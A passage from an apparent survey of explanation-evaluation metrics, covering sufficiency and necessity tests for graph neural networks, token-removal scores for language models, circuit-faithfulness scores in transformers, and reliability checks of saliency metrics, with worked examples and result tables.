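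For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps every node in the explanation and keeps each of the other nodes with probability 0.5, along with the edges between the nodes that remain. The explanation scores 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. This test follows the idea of Robust Fidelity but removes far more of the graph. For a 17-atom molecule with a three-atom nitro group as its explanation, the model receives ten atoms on average, which is the size of the smallest molecule in MUTAG.

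For necessity, the evaluator removes the whole explanation and also drops each remaining node with probability 0.5. An explanation scores 1 if the prediction changes. In the same molecule, the ordinary necessity test (Fid+) would leave 14 atoms and 16 bonds. AIM leaves seven atoms on average and about four bonds, because a bond remains only if both of its atoms do. These form a few disconnected fragments, much further from the training data than the input for Fid+. The prediction may also change because half of the other atoms are gone, which would count in favour of any explanation, even a bad one. Proszewska and Siddharth introduced the sampling to reduce the distribution problem, but for necessity it probably makes the problem worse. Removing a random part of the explanation and keeping the rest of the graph would be closer to Robust Fidelity.

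Proszewska and Siddharth also leave out sparsity because, they argue, it rewards short explanations even when these omit important features. But AIM's sufficiency and necessity scores tend to favour larger explanations, as ordinary fidelity does, and AIM has no separate penalty for size. When no accepted explanation exists, they set the cut-off for including a node to maximise the sum of the two scores, so the procedure itself can favour large explanations.

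## Scores based on robustness and generalization

Two other methods score an explanation without deleting it. OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness, where OOD means out-of-distribution) keeps the explanation in place, perturbs the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The Explanation-Generalization Score trains new models to focus on what an explainer picks out, without removing anything from the inputs, and tests them on a different kind of data.

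### Attacking everything except the explanation

OAR adapts an idea from *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020). They object that filling removed pixels with black favours explanations that highlight bright pixels and omit, for example, a dark-coloured dog. They look for the smallest change to a set of features that alters the predicted class, rather than removing the features. For a good explanation, this change should be large when only the features outside the explanation can vary (sufficiency) and small when only the features in the explanation can vary (necessity).

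Suppose a model predicts class 1 whenever 3a + b is above 0, and a and b are both 1, so the sum is 4. To change the class, a must fall by about 1.33 or b must fall by 4. Feature a is therefore the better one-feature explanation on both tests. Hsieh and colleagues plot both quantities against explanation size, which gives counterparts to the Fid− and Fid+ curves.

*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies only the sufficiency test to graphs. It first defines an explanation's robustness as the smallest number of edges outside the explanation that an attacker must add or delete to change the predicted class. But if the explanation is good, such a change may not exist, and even when one does, the smallest is hard to find. The paper therefore makes random changes instead and measures how far the output moves. *Explainable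 Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) points out that this is no longer an adversarial attack, despite the method's name.

The evaluator does the following:

1. Train an autoencoder on the data set, to judge later how typical a graph is.
2. Delete a small, preset share of the graph's edges at random, sparing the explanation. Repeat this to get many damaged graphs.
3. Run the classifier on each damaged graph and record the probability of the class it predicted for the intact graph.
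4. Average these probabilities, giving less weight to graphs that the autoencoder finds unusual.

A high average means that the prediction holds up as long as the explanation is intact.

### Down-weighting unfamiliar graphs

The weights are there because edges are either present or absent. An evaluator can change a pixel slightly, but deleting a single bond can already break a carbon ring and leave an impossible molecule. The autoencoder compresses each node to a few numbers and predicts from them which nodes share an edge. Its reconstruction loss L is high when it predicts poorly, which Fang and colleagues treat as a sign that the graph is unlike the training data:

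weight of graph i = (1 / L of graph i) / Σ (1 / L of graph j), summed over all damaged graphs j

OAR = Σ weight of graph i × output for graph i

Suppose three damaged graphs have losses of 1, 1 and 4 and outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, so OAR is 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.63. In Fang and colleagues' examples, molecules with broken carbon rings got low weights.

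The weights are only relative, however. If the losses were 10, 10 and 40, the weights would be the same, although all three graphs would be much less typical. The weighting favours the most typical of the damaged graphs, but the evaluator can't tell from the weights whether any of them is typical.

SimOAR, the faster version, drops the autoencoder and takes a plain average. It relies on making only a few deletions to keep the graphs realistic. Fang and colleagues justify the plain average by observing that graphs with the same number of deletions usually have similar losses, and so similar weights. But the two versions sometimes give very different scores. For PGExplainer on MNIST-sp, a set of handwritten digits converted into graphs, OAR was 64% and SimOAR 33%. Nearly equal weights wouldn't produce such a gap, so either the losses varied more than Fang and colleagues suggest or the two versions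 used different settings.

### Agreement with known explanations

Fang and colleagues scored six explainers on MNIST-sp, Mutagenicity, and two sets of artificial graphs, BA3 and TR3. They ranked the explainers by recall, the share of the accepted explanation's edges that each one found, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each evaluation score. The table shows the share of explainer pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, so chance would give 0.5. The ordinary score here is the model's output on the explanation alone, as in Fid−. DSE is an earlier method that uses a generative model to build a complete graph around the explanation.

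| Data set | Ordinary score | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

OAR was best or tied for best everywhere, and SimOAR also beat the older scores. But six explainers make only 15 pairs, so swapping one pair changes a figure by 0.07. On MNIST-sp, the paper also misorders two explainers, ranking one with 43.98% recall above one with 44.39%. Correcting this raises SimOAR's figure to 1.00 and lowers OAR's to 0.87.

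Fang and colleagues blame DSE's results on how the generator completes molecules. In their example, molecules with chlorine nearly always also contain an amino group, so the generator adds one when it builds a molecule around the chlorine. The classifier then predicts "mutagenic", and DSE attributes that prediction to the chlorine.

A second test used random connected subgraphs of a fixed size, each containing a known share of the accepted explanation. OAR and SimOAR tended to rise with that share. The ordinary score and DSE fell as the subgraphs approached the full accepted explanation.

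The evidence is weaker for individual explanations than for averages over many graphs. On four tasks that classify single nodes, Fang and colleagues checked whether explanations with higher recall also had higher scores. Agreement was 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR and 0.30 to 0.41 for the ordinary score. By the paper's formula, a random score would get about 0.5, or somewhat less if many explanations tie on recall. OAR clearly did better than the ordinary score, but using it to choose between two such explanations would be little better than guessing.

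SimOAR took 0.65 to 1.03 milliseconds per graph, about seven times as long as the ordinary score, and OAR took 1.16 to 1.78 milliseconds. These times evidently exclude training the autoencoder, which took 93.7% of OAR's total time on the 70,000 graphs of MNIST-sp. SimOAR doesn't need this training, so it saves much more time than the per-graph figures show. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR, partly because users don't have to trust a second opaque network.

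### Sufficient, but only nearby

OAR measures only whether the prediction stays the same when the explanation is left intact and the rest of the input is lightly perturbed. SimOAR is nearly the same as the sufficiency half of Robust Fidelity, and it fails in the same way when evidence is redundant. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the model's prediction, light perturbation rarely breaks both, so even a useless explanation scores well.

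Robust Fidelity deletes a share of the edges outside the explanation, while the number SimOAR deletes depends on the whole graph. Suppose the prediction for a 19-bond molecule depends on one bond that the explanation missed, and the evaluator using SimOAR deletes two bonds. If the explanation has four bonds, two deletions among the other 15 include the missed bond 13% of the time. If the explainer adds ten irrelevant bonds, only five remain outside, and the chance rises to 40%. The score gets worse even though the explanation still contains its original four bonds, so evaluators should use SimOAR to compare only explanations of the same size.

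Neither version of OAR tests necessity. If an explanation already contains everything the model uses, adding irrelevant edges does not lower its score, and every explanation looks perfect if the model gives the same answer for every graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a necessity test that could fill this gap. The test deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, set by the average graph size in the data. If the explanation includes irrelevant edges, some of the deletions fall on them instead of on edges the model uses, which lowers the score. When explanations from one network grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this score fell from 54 to 34, while the necessity half of Robust Fidelity rose from 18 to 21.

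OAR also relies on random deletions being a fair sample of the changes that matter. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, choosing different changes can move a sufficiency score across its whole range. In their experiment on artificial graphs, deleting random edges gave a different ranking of three networks than swapping in the background of another graph, though the margins were no larger than the variation between training runs. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also cautions that robustness tests in general don't guarantee that the altered inputs stay within the model's distribution. OAR makes unfamiliar graphs less likely to dominate the result but doesn't exclude them.

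### The Explanation-Generalization Score

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid unfamiliar inputs by always giving the model complete graphs. They start from the idea that a feature which causes the label should keep predicting it when the data change, while a merely correlated feature may stop working. For each explainer, they do the following:

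1. Divide the data into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary graph network on one group.
2. Explain its predictions and keep the top-ranked 30% of nodes in each graph. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often among these nodes.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern as important.
4. Train a second network on the same group, with a penalty for being sensitive to the unmarked nodes.
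5. Compare the two networks on the other three groups.

The penalty enters the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (sensitivity to node v)², summed over the unmarked nodes v

Sensitivity is the gradient of the log-probabilities with respect to the node's features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the relative gain in accuracy:

EGS = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without guidance) / accuracy without guidance × 100%

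If guidance raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5%. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. For each training group, they report the highest of three results, one for each of the other groups.

Like the retraining methods, this procedure tests new models instead of the one the explainer described. Its penalty applies only to the nodes' features, so the guided network can still use the shape of the unmarked part of the graph.

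### Results from 11,200 models

The experiments used two sets of 750 artificial graphs, one with triangles as the distinguishing pattern and one with pentagons, and two sets of molecules, 4,592 labelled for mutagenicity and 1,946 labelled by whether they contain fluoride and a carbonyl group. They trained 11,200 models in total, covering four types of graph network and five repetitions, with guidance from eight explainers, with guidance from the accepted explanations, or with no guidance.

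Guidance from the accepted explanations improved a graph attention network's accuracy in all 32 comparisons in the main results, which cover two properties for each data set and four training groups for each property:

| Data set | Lowest EGS | Highest EGS |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 3.06% | 10.58% |
| Pentagons | 0.58% | 7.76% |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.33% | 5.04% |
| Mutagenicity | 0.01% | 10.35% |

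Reporting the highest of three results makes a positive score likely even if guidance has no effect. If the three differences were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest would be positive seven times out of eight. The size of the gains is therefore better evidence than their sign. But for the group of triangle graphs with the largest gain, 10.58%, guidance lowered accuracy on held-out graphs of the same kind from 0.69 to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

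Guidance from the eight explainers helped less. On the mutagenicity data, divided by molecular weight, most explainers had positive scores but scored well below the accepted explanations. One explainer, which multiplies each input by its gradient, had negative scores for two of the four groups.

Many explainers scored exactly zero on the triangle graphs. The most common pattern among their top-ranked nodes was often three nodes in a row, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important. With nothing to penalise, the "guided" network trained exactly like the ordinary one. Such a zero results from how the method summarises explanations and doesn't show whether they were right. Reducing each explainer to one pattern also puts it at a disadvantage on the mutagenicity data, where several chemical groups count as causes and the accepted explanations can mark them all.

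### A faithful explanation that should fail

EGS measures whether the pattern that an explainer tends to pick out is a stable cause of the label, which is a property of the data, not of the model. Suppose that most light mutagens contain chlorine, and a model trained on light molecules relies on it. A faithful explainer highlights the chlorine. Guidance towards chlorine then lowers accuracy on heavy molecules, say from 0.70 to 0.55, for an EGS of −21%. An unfaithful explainer that highlights nitro groups, which the model does not use, might raise accuracy to 0.85 and score +21%.

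Both scores would correctly measure what EGS is designed to measure, but they would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the model relies on.

A low score can also come from the guided network rather than the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a network that selects exactly the right subgraph can still predict less accurately when the data shifts if the rest of the graph influences its output. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal checked for this influence with the accepted explanations and found that the guided networks relied mainly on the marked nodes, especially in the molecular data.

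### Which shift, and which features survive it

EGS works only if the spurious pattern loses its predictive value between groups. If chlorine accompanied mutagenicity equally often in light and heavy molecules, guidance towards chlorine would do no harm, and EGS could reward chlorine as a cause. Dividing molecules by weight doesn't ensure that the spurious correlation changes. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that many popular tests of generalization don't include the shifts in spurious correlations that would hurt a model.

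Average accuracy can hide a failure even when the correlation does change. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of unfamiliar examples can make spurious correlations look harmless. EGS averages over a group of graphs and then keeps only the best of three groups, so it could easily miss such a failure.

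The premise that causal features generalize better is disputed. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, on both familiar and new domains. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some non-causal features in these data helped because they were stable across domains, and that several of the supposedly causal features were not stable.

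The reply defends the theory but leaves a problem for EGS. An explainer could score well by finding a stable feature that causes nothing, and a real cause could score badly if its relation to the label shifts. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal don't test this in their experiments. They removed every molecule whose label disagreed with the accepted chemical patterns, so in their data the patterns predict the label perfectly in every group.

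## Curves for language models: removing tokens and internal connections

Researchers test explanations of language models by removing words from the text, or by leaving the text intact and cutting connections inside the model. Both tests give curves of output against explanation size, and both can put the model in a state that never arose in training.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For explanations that rank tokens, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores. If x is the text, r the top-ranked tokens and f the probability of the class the model originally predicted, then:

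comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

These are Fid+ and Fid− under other names. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

DeYoung and colleagues compute each score at five explanation sizes, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and average the results. Three of the five sizes are 10% or less, so the average gives more weight to small explanations than the area under the same curve would. The smallest sizes mean little on short texts. Examples in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the evidence for each answer, average 16 tokens, so 5% is less than one token.

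The table compares three rankings for models built on BERT. Attention ranks tokens by how much weight the model gives them when it combines information.

| Data set and ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
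| e-SNLI, random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed with the human-marked evidence better than LIME did, but LIME did better on both removal scores. On e-SNLI, the tokens with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random tokens did. LIME, like the removal scores, works by hiding words, so part of its lead may come from the kind of matching advantage that Di Mauro and colleagues measured on graphs.

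### Three ways to take out a token

Deleting a token shortens the text and moves the remaining words together. The result can be a normal sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was bad". Deleting half of the tokens usually leaves fragments that nobody would write.

Masking replaces a token with a placeholder, so the other tokens keep their positions. BERT was trained with this placeholder, learning to fill in the missing words. Decoder-only models such as Llama, which generate text one token at a time, normally have no such placeholder.

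An evaluator can instead set the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. Unlike deletion, this keeps the token's position in the sequence, and other tokens can still attend to it. Hase and colleagues removed the same words from film reviews by zeroing and by masking, and found that zeroing can do more damage.

### Controlling how much text remains

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, start from an earlier "soft" test that zeroes embeddings at random. A token with an importance score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. The evaluator measures the distance D between the model's original probabilities for the next token and its probabilities after the zeroing, then compares this with D₀, the distance when every embedding is zero:

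soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

The necessity version reverses the probabilities, so important tokens tend to be removed, and divides the resulting distance by D₀. Higher values are better in both versions.

The sufficiency test is flawed because an explainer that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the power that makes the average score equal a target π. For example, four tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 have an average of 0.41. If the target is 0.6, the power is one half, because the square roots 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.6. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Repeating the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the explainer's overall score.

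The correction greatly changes the ranking of explainers. These are the sufficiency results for Llama on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own explainer, and Value Zeroing scores tokens by the effect of blanking their internal representations.

| Ranking | Expected words kept | Original score | Area with π controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
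| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Among eight methods, random scores ranked second on the original test and last on the controlled one. Attention rose from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second.

No explainer clearly led on sufficiency when scores were averaged over five data sets, while Grad-ELLM had the best average for necessity with both Llama and a second model, Mistral. Its lead with Mistral was small, at 0.520 against 0.517 for the next explainer. With Llama, the lead depended on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398; without that data set, it would rank fourth. Every ranking, including the random one, scored above 1.5 on BoolQ with Llama, which means that partly zeroed text changed the output more than fully zeroed text did, so D₀ is evidently a poor reference value there.

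The power transformation can't change a score of exactly 0, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. So if an explainer gives half of the tokens a score of 0, the average can't rise above 0.5.

Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural ones. On SST-2, explainers beat random scores only when π was above about a half. Huang and Chan suggest that the task may need more context than small explanations provide, or that the explainers put the top tokens in the wrong order. It is also possible that a text with most of its embeddings zeroed is so unlike the model's training data that the choice of remaining tokens hardly matters.

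They also ran the test with the attention weights fixed at their values for the intact text. Changes in the output then come mainly from the missing content, whereas in the ordinary test they can also come from changes in the attention weights.

### Answers from memory

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. They discuss self-explanations, the reasons a model writes for its own answers, but the argument applies to any ranking of words. A large model may ignore the text and answer from stored knowledge. It may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. It may also react to how strange the altered text is, for example by refusing to answer.

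An unchanged answer is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a passage states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model still answers "Canberra" after the evaluator removes that sentence. One possibility, which Herrewijnen and colleagues mention, is that the model never used the passage, so an explanation that highlights the sentence is wrong. Another is that the model used the sentence when it was present and answered from memory once it was removed. As with the two nitro groups, the evidence is then redundant, but here one copy is stored inside the model. Passages about invented facts would help distinguish the two cases, because the model can't supply those answers from memory.

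Herrewijnen and colleagues add that even a missing comma can change a large model's output, and that the same prompt can give different answers in different runs. These problems are easier to handle, because an evaluator can compare the explanation with random tokens, repeat the runs, or record probabilities instead of generated answers. The objections don't apply equally to every text model, since ordinary fidelity did well on the small classifiers in the F-Fidelity experiments.

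### Circuits inside the model

A transformer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components can read. The model is therefore a graph, with an edge from every component to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that supposedly carries out a particular task.

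The most studied task is indirect object identification. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers worked out by hand a circuit for this task that uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

To test a circuit, an evaluator gives the model the intact sentence, lets the circuit run normally, and replaces the values passed along every edge outside the circuit. This is a sufficiency test like Fid−, except that the edges are in the model rather than in its input. Although the text is ordinary, the replacements may produce activations (the numbers that the model's components compute) unlike those that ordinary text produces.

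| Replacement | Value used | How it can create an unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every number | Later components may depend on an output that is never close to 0 |
| Mean | Average over many prompts | If the output is always near −1 or 1, an average of 0 never occurs |
| Resampling | Output for another prompt | The value is real but may conflict with what other components carry |

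Replacing activations with zero is the hardest to justify, because nothing makes zero a neutral value. Averaging and resampling usually stay closer to normal activations, and they remove only what varies between prompts. If every prompt should be followed by a name, they leave that information in place.

Even resampling, which looks safest because each value comes from a real run, may produce a new combination of values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case where all natural states lie within a fixed distance of a centre. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), the distance is 1, and two natural states are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Replacing the second number of the first state with 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies 1.27 from the centre.

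Researchers reduce such conflicts by resampling from a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for the information under study. For the sentence about Mary and John, the counterfactual prompt could be the same sentence with three different names, so that no name is repeated.

A replacement can also give the expected result through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by building extra pathways into an existing language model. These pathways do nothing when the model runs normally on the test prompts, so the researchers know which replacements mislead and can score methods for detecting them.

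### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the score of the hand-made circuit depends on these choices. The logit difference is the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names, and the score is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces. The original evaluation, which used mean replacement of whole components, gave 87%. Resampling gave lower scores, and replacing individual edges gave higher ones. The version closest to the discoverers' description of the circuit had a median score well above 100%.

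The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real prompts, a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to 0.

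Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that they had compiled from known programs. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. The circuit needs this edge under zero replacement, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling from another text, which leaves it unchanged. Three search algorithms that used resampling seemed to make mistakes when judged against the circuit for zero replacement, but made none when judged against the circuit for resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the replacement and the output measure.

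### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component carried. "Spoofing" is the effect of false or conflicting information in the replacement value, including when it produces internal states that never arose in training. This closely matches the earlier split of Fid+ into lost information and the effect of an artificial input.

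Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that brings the altered model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones:

a* = the value a that minimises the average of loss(output with the component set to a, original output)

Zero, mean and resampled values also contain no information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage they cause to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero replacement, 33% of that under mean replacement and 18% of that under resampling. By this reasoning, spoofing accounted for at least two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance.

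The choice of replacement also changes the curve of loss against circuit size. Among circuits that kept 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under mean replacement and 88% lower than under resampling.

However, a lower loss does not necessarily mean a more accurate measure. The constants are trained on the task, so together they can compensate for gaps in a circuit, much as fine-tuning can. The constant that gives the lowest loss may also be a value that the component never produces.

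### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned circuit testing into a standard benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks (the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models, with fixed counterfactual prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit C is:

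faithfulness = [m(C) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Here m is the difference between the logits for the answer to the original prompt and the answer to the counterfactual one. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

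CPR = area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better)

CMD = area between the curve and the line at 1 (lower is better)

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) treats any departure from the full model as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for one method on the same task and model. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a curve with an area of 3.20 lies 2.20 above 1 on average, so its CMD would be at least 2.20. Presumably one set left out the edges that work against the right answer and the other kept them.

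Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, with no measurements in between. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges can add only about 0.01 to CMD if faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, although a person could hope to understand only small circuits. A curve that stays at 0 until half of the edges are restored has a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, so even a random half of the edges recovered almost nothing.

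The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small on the name task, and for a small model they trained to contain a known circuit. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, while the exact method performs every replacement. The last column gives the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one.

| Ranking method | CMD, GPT-2 | Known circuit |
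|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Exact, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Counterfactual replacement scores far better on CMD, but the benchmark also uses it for testing, and Mueller and colleagues expected this match to help. The advantage disappears on the known circuit. The exact method, which had the best CMD here, ranked the known edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples hurt its results, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are missing.

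In the competition, averaging the scores of several methods raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the name task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another entry left out edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. It matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks, but it did worse for Llama on the colour questions, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for an older method.

### Other prompts, other tasks and the model's mistakes

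A circuit can fail on small variations of its task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges on variants of the name task. One circuit, found by attribution patching on prompts with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. A negative value means the circuit did worse than an empty circuit.

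Removing a circuit can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the circuit's task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then set each circuit's activations to zero. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of similar components, the usual control. But for circuits found with one attribution method, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Replacing activations with their means led to the same conclusions. The circuits largely shared their MLP blocks, which evidently matter for almost everything the model does.

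Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Typically, about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. For circuits of larger components, the figure was 89%.

Average faithfulness can also hide how a circuit behaves when the model is wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked separately how often circuits gave the model's own answer on prompts it got right and on prompts it got wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so these cases barely affect an average. The results for the hand-made circuit were:

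| Replacement | Faithfulness | Same answer, model right | Same answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With mean replacement, the circuit nearly always gave the right name, even when the model did not. The optimal constants reproduced the fewest of the model's errors, perhaps because training fitted them to prompts that the model almost always answers correctly. Resampling reproduced more errors, but it also made the circuit fail on more prompts that the model answered correctly. With only two names to choose from, a less accurate circuit will match some of the model's errors by chance.

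Adding 63 head-and-position combinations to the circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. The best random addition of the same kind reached 41.3%.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues recommend plotting separate curves for correct and wrong answers against circuit size. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges in Google's Gemma reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Such a gap arises partly because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. On the same questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. But it reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as nearly tied as the errors. On the name task, the gap remained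 even when the correct answers were as nearly tied as the errors.

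## Do the scores measure what they claim to measure?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tests scores for image explanations the way psychologists test questionnaires, by checking whether they give consistent results, a property called reliability. A score must be reliable to measure anything well, but it may still measure the wrong thing.

### Checking scores like a questionnaire

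They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four explainers with an edge detector, which ignores the model. Two of their three scores come from deletion tests, which replace up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and average the fall in the network's output. The first test replaces the most relevant pixels first, and the second replaces the least relevant first. A good explainer should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second. The third score replaces pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's importance with the fall it causes.

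In their analogy, each image is an examiner who grades all the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the examiners agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If every image ranks the explainers in the same order, alpha is 1, and if the orders are random, it is 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. For the four explainers, with 100 pixels replaced in the deletion tests, the results were:

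| Score | Pixels replaced by average colour | Pixels replaced by random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48. Low agreement means that an average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to which explainer to trust on the next image. The scores could still be correct, because one explainer may really be better on some images and worse on others.

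The two deletion tests also ranked the explainers in opposite orders. The edge detector did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first, although it does not use the model at all. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, which an evaluator can replace without losing much information. Explainers that assign negative scores did badly on the same test, which begins by removing the strongest evidence against the class. On most images the model was already more than 99% confident, so removing this evidence could hardly raise its output. On images where its confidence was 80% or less, these explainers did better than a random order.

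For each explainer, the two deletion scores were positively correlated across images, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. If both scores measured the quality of an explanation, the correlations should be negative, because a large fall in the output is good in one test and bad in the other. A likely reason is that the output falls easily on some images whichever pixels the evaluator replaces.

Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model and present their results as an example of what can go wrong. Rong and colleagues later reduced the conflict between the two removal orders by using a less conspicuous filler for the removed pixels, so the conflict was partly due to how pixels were removed.

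### Same name, different settings

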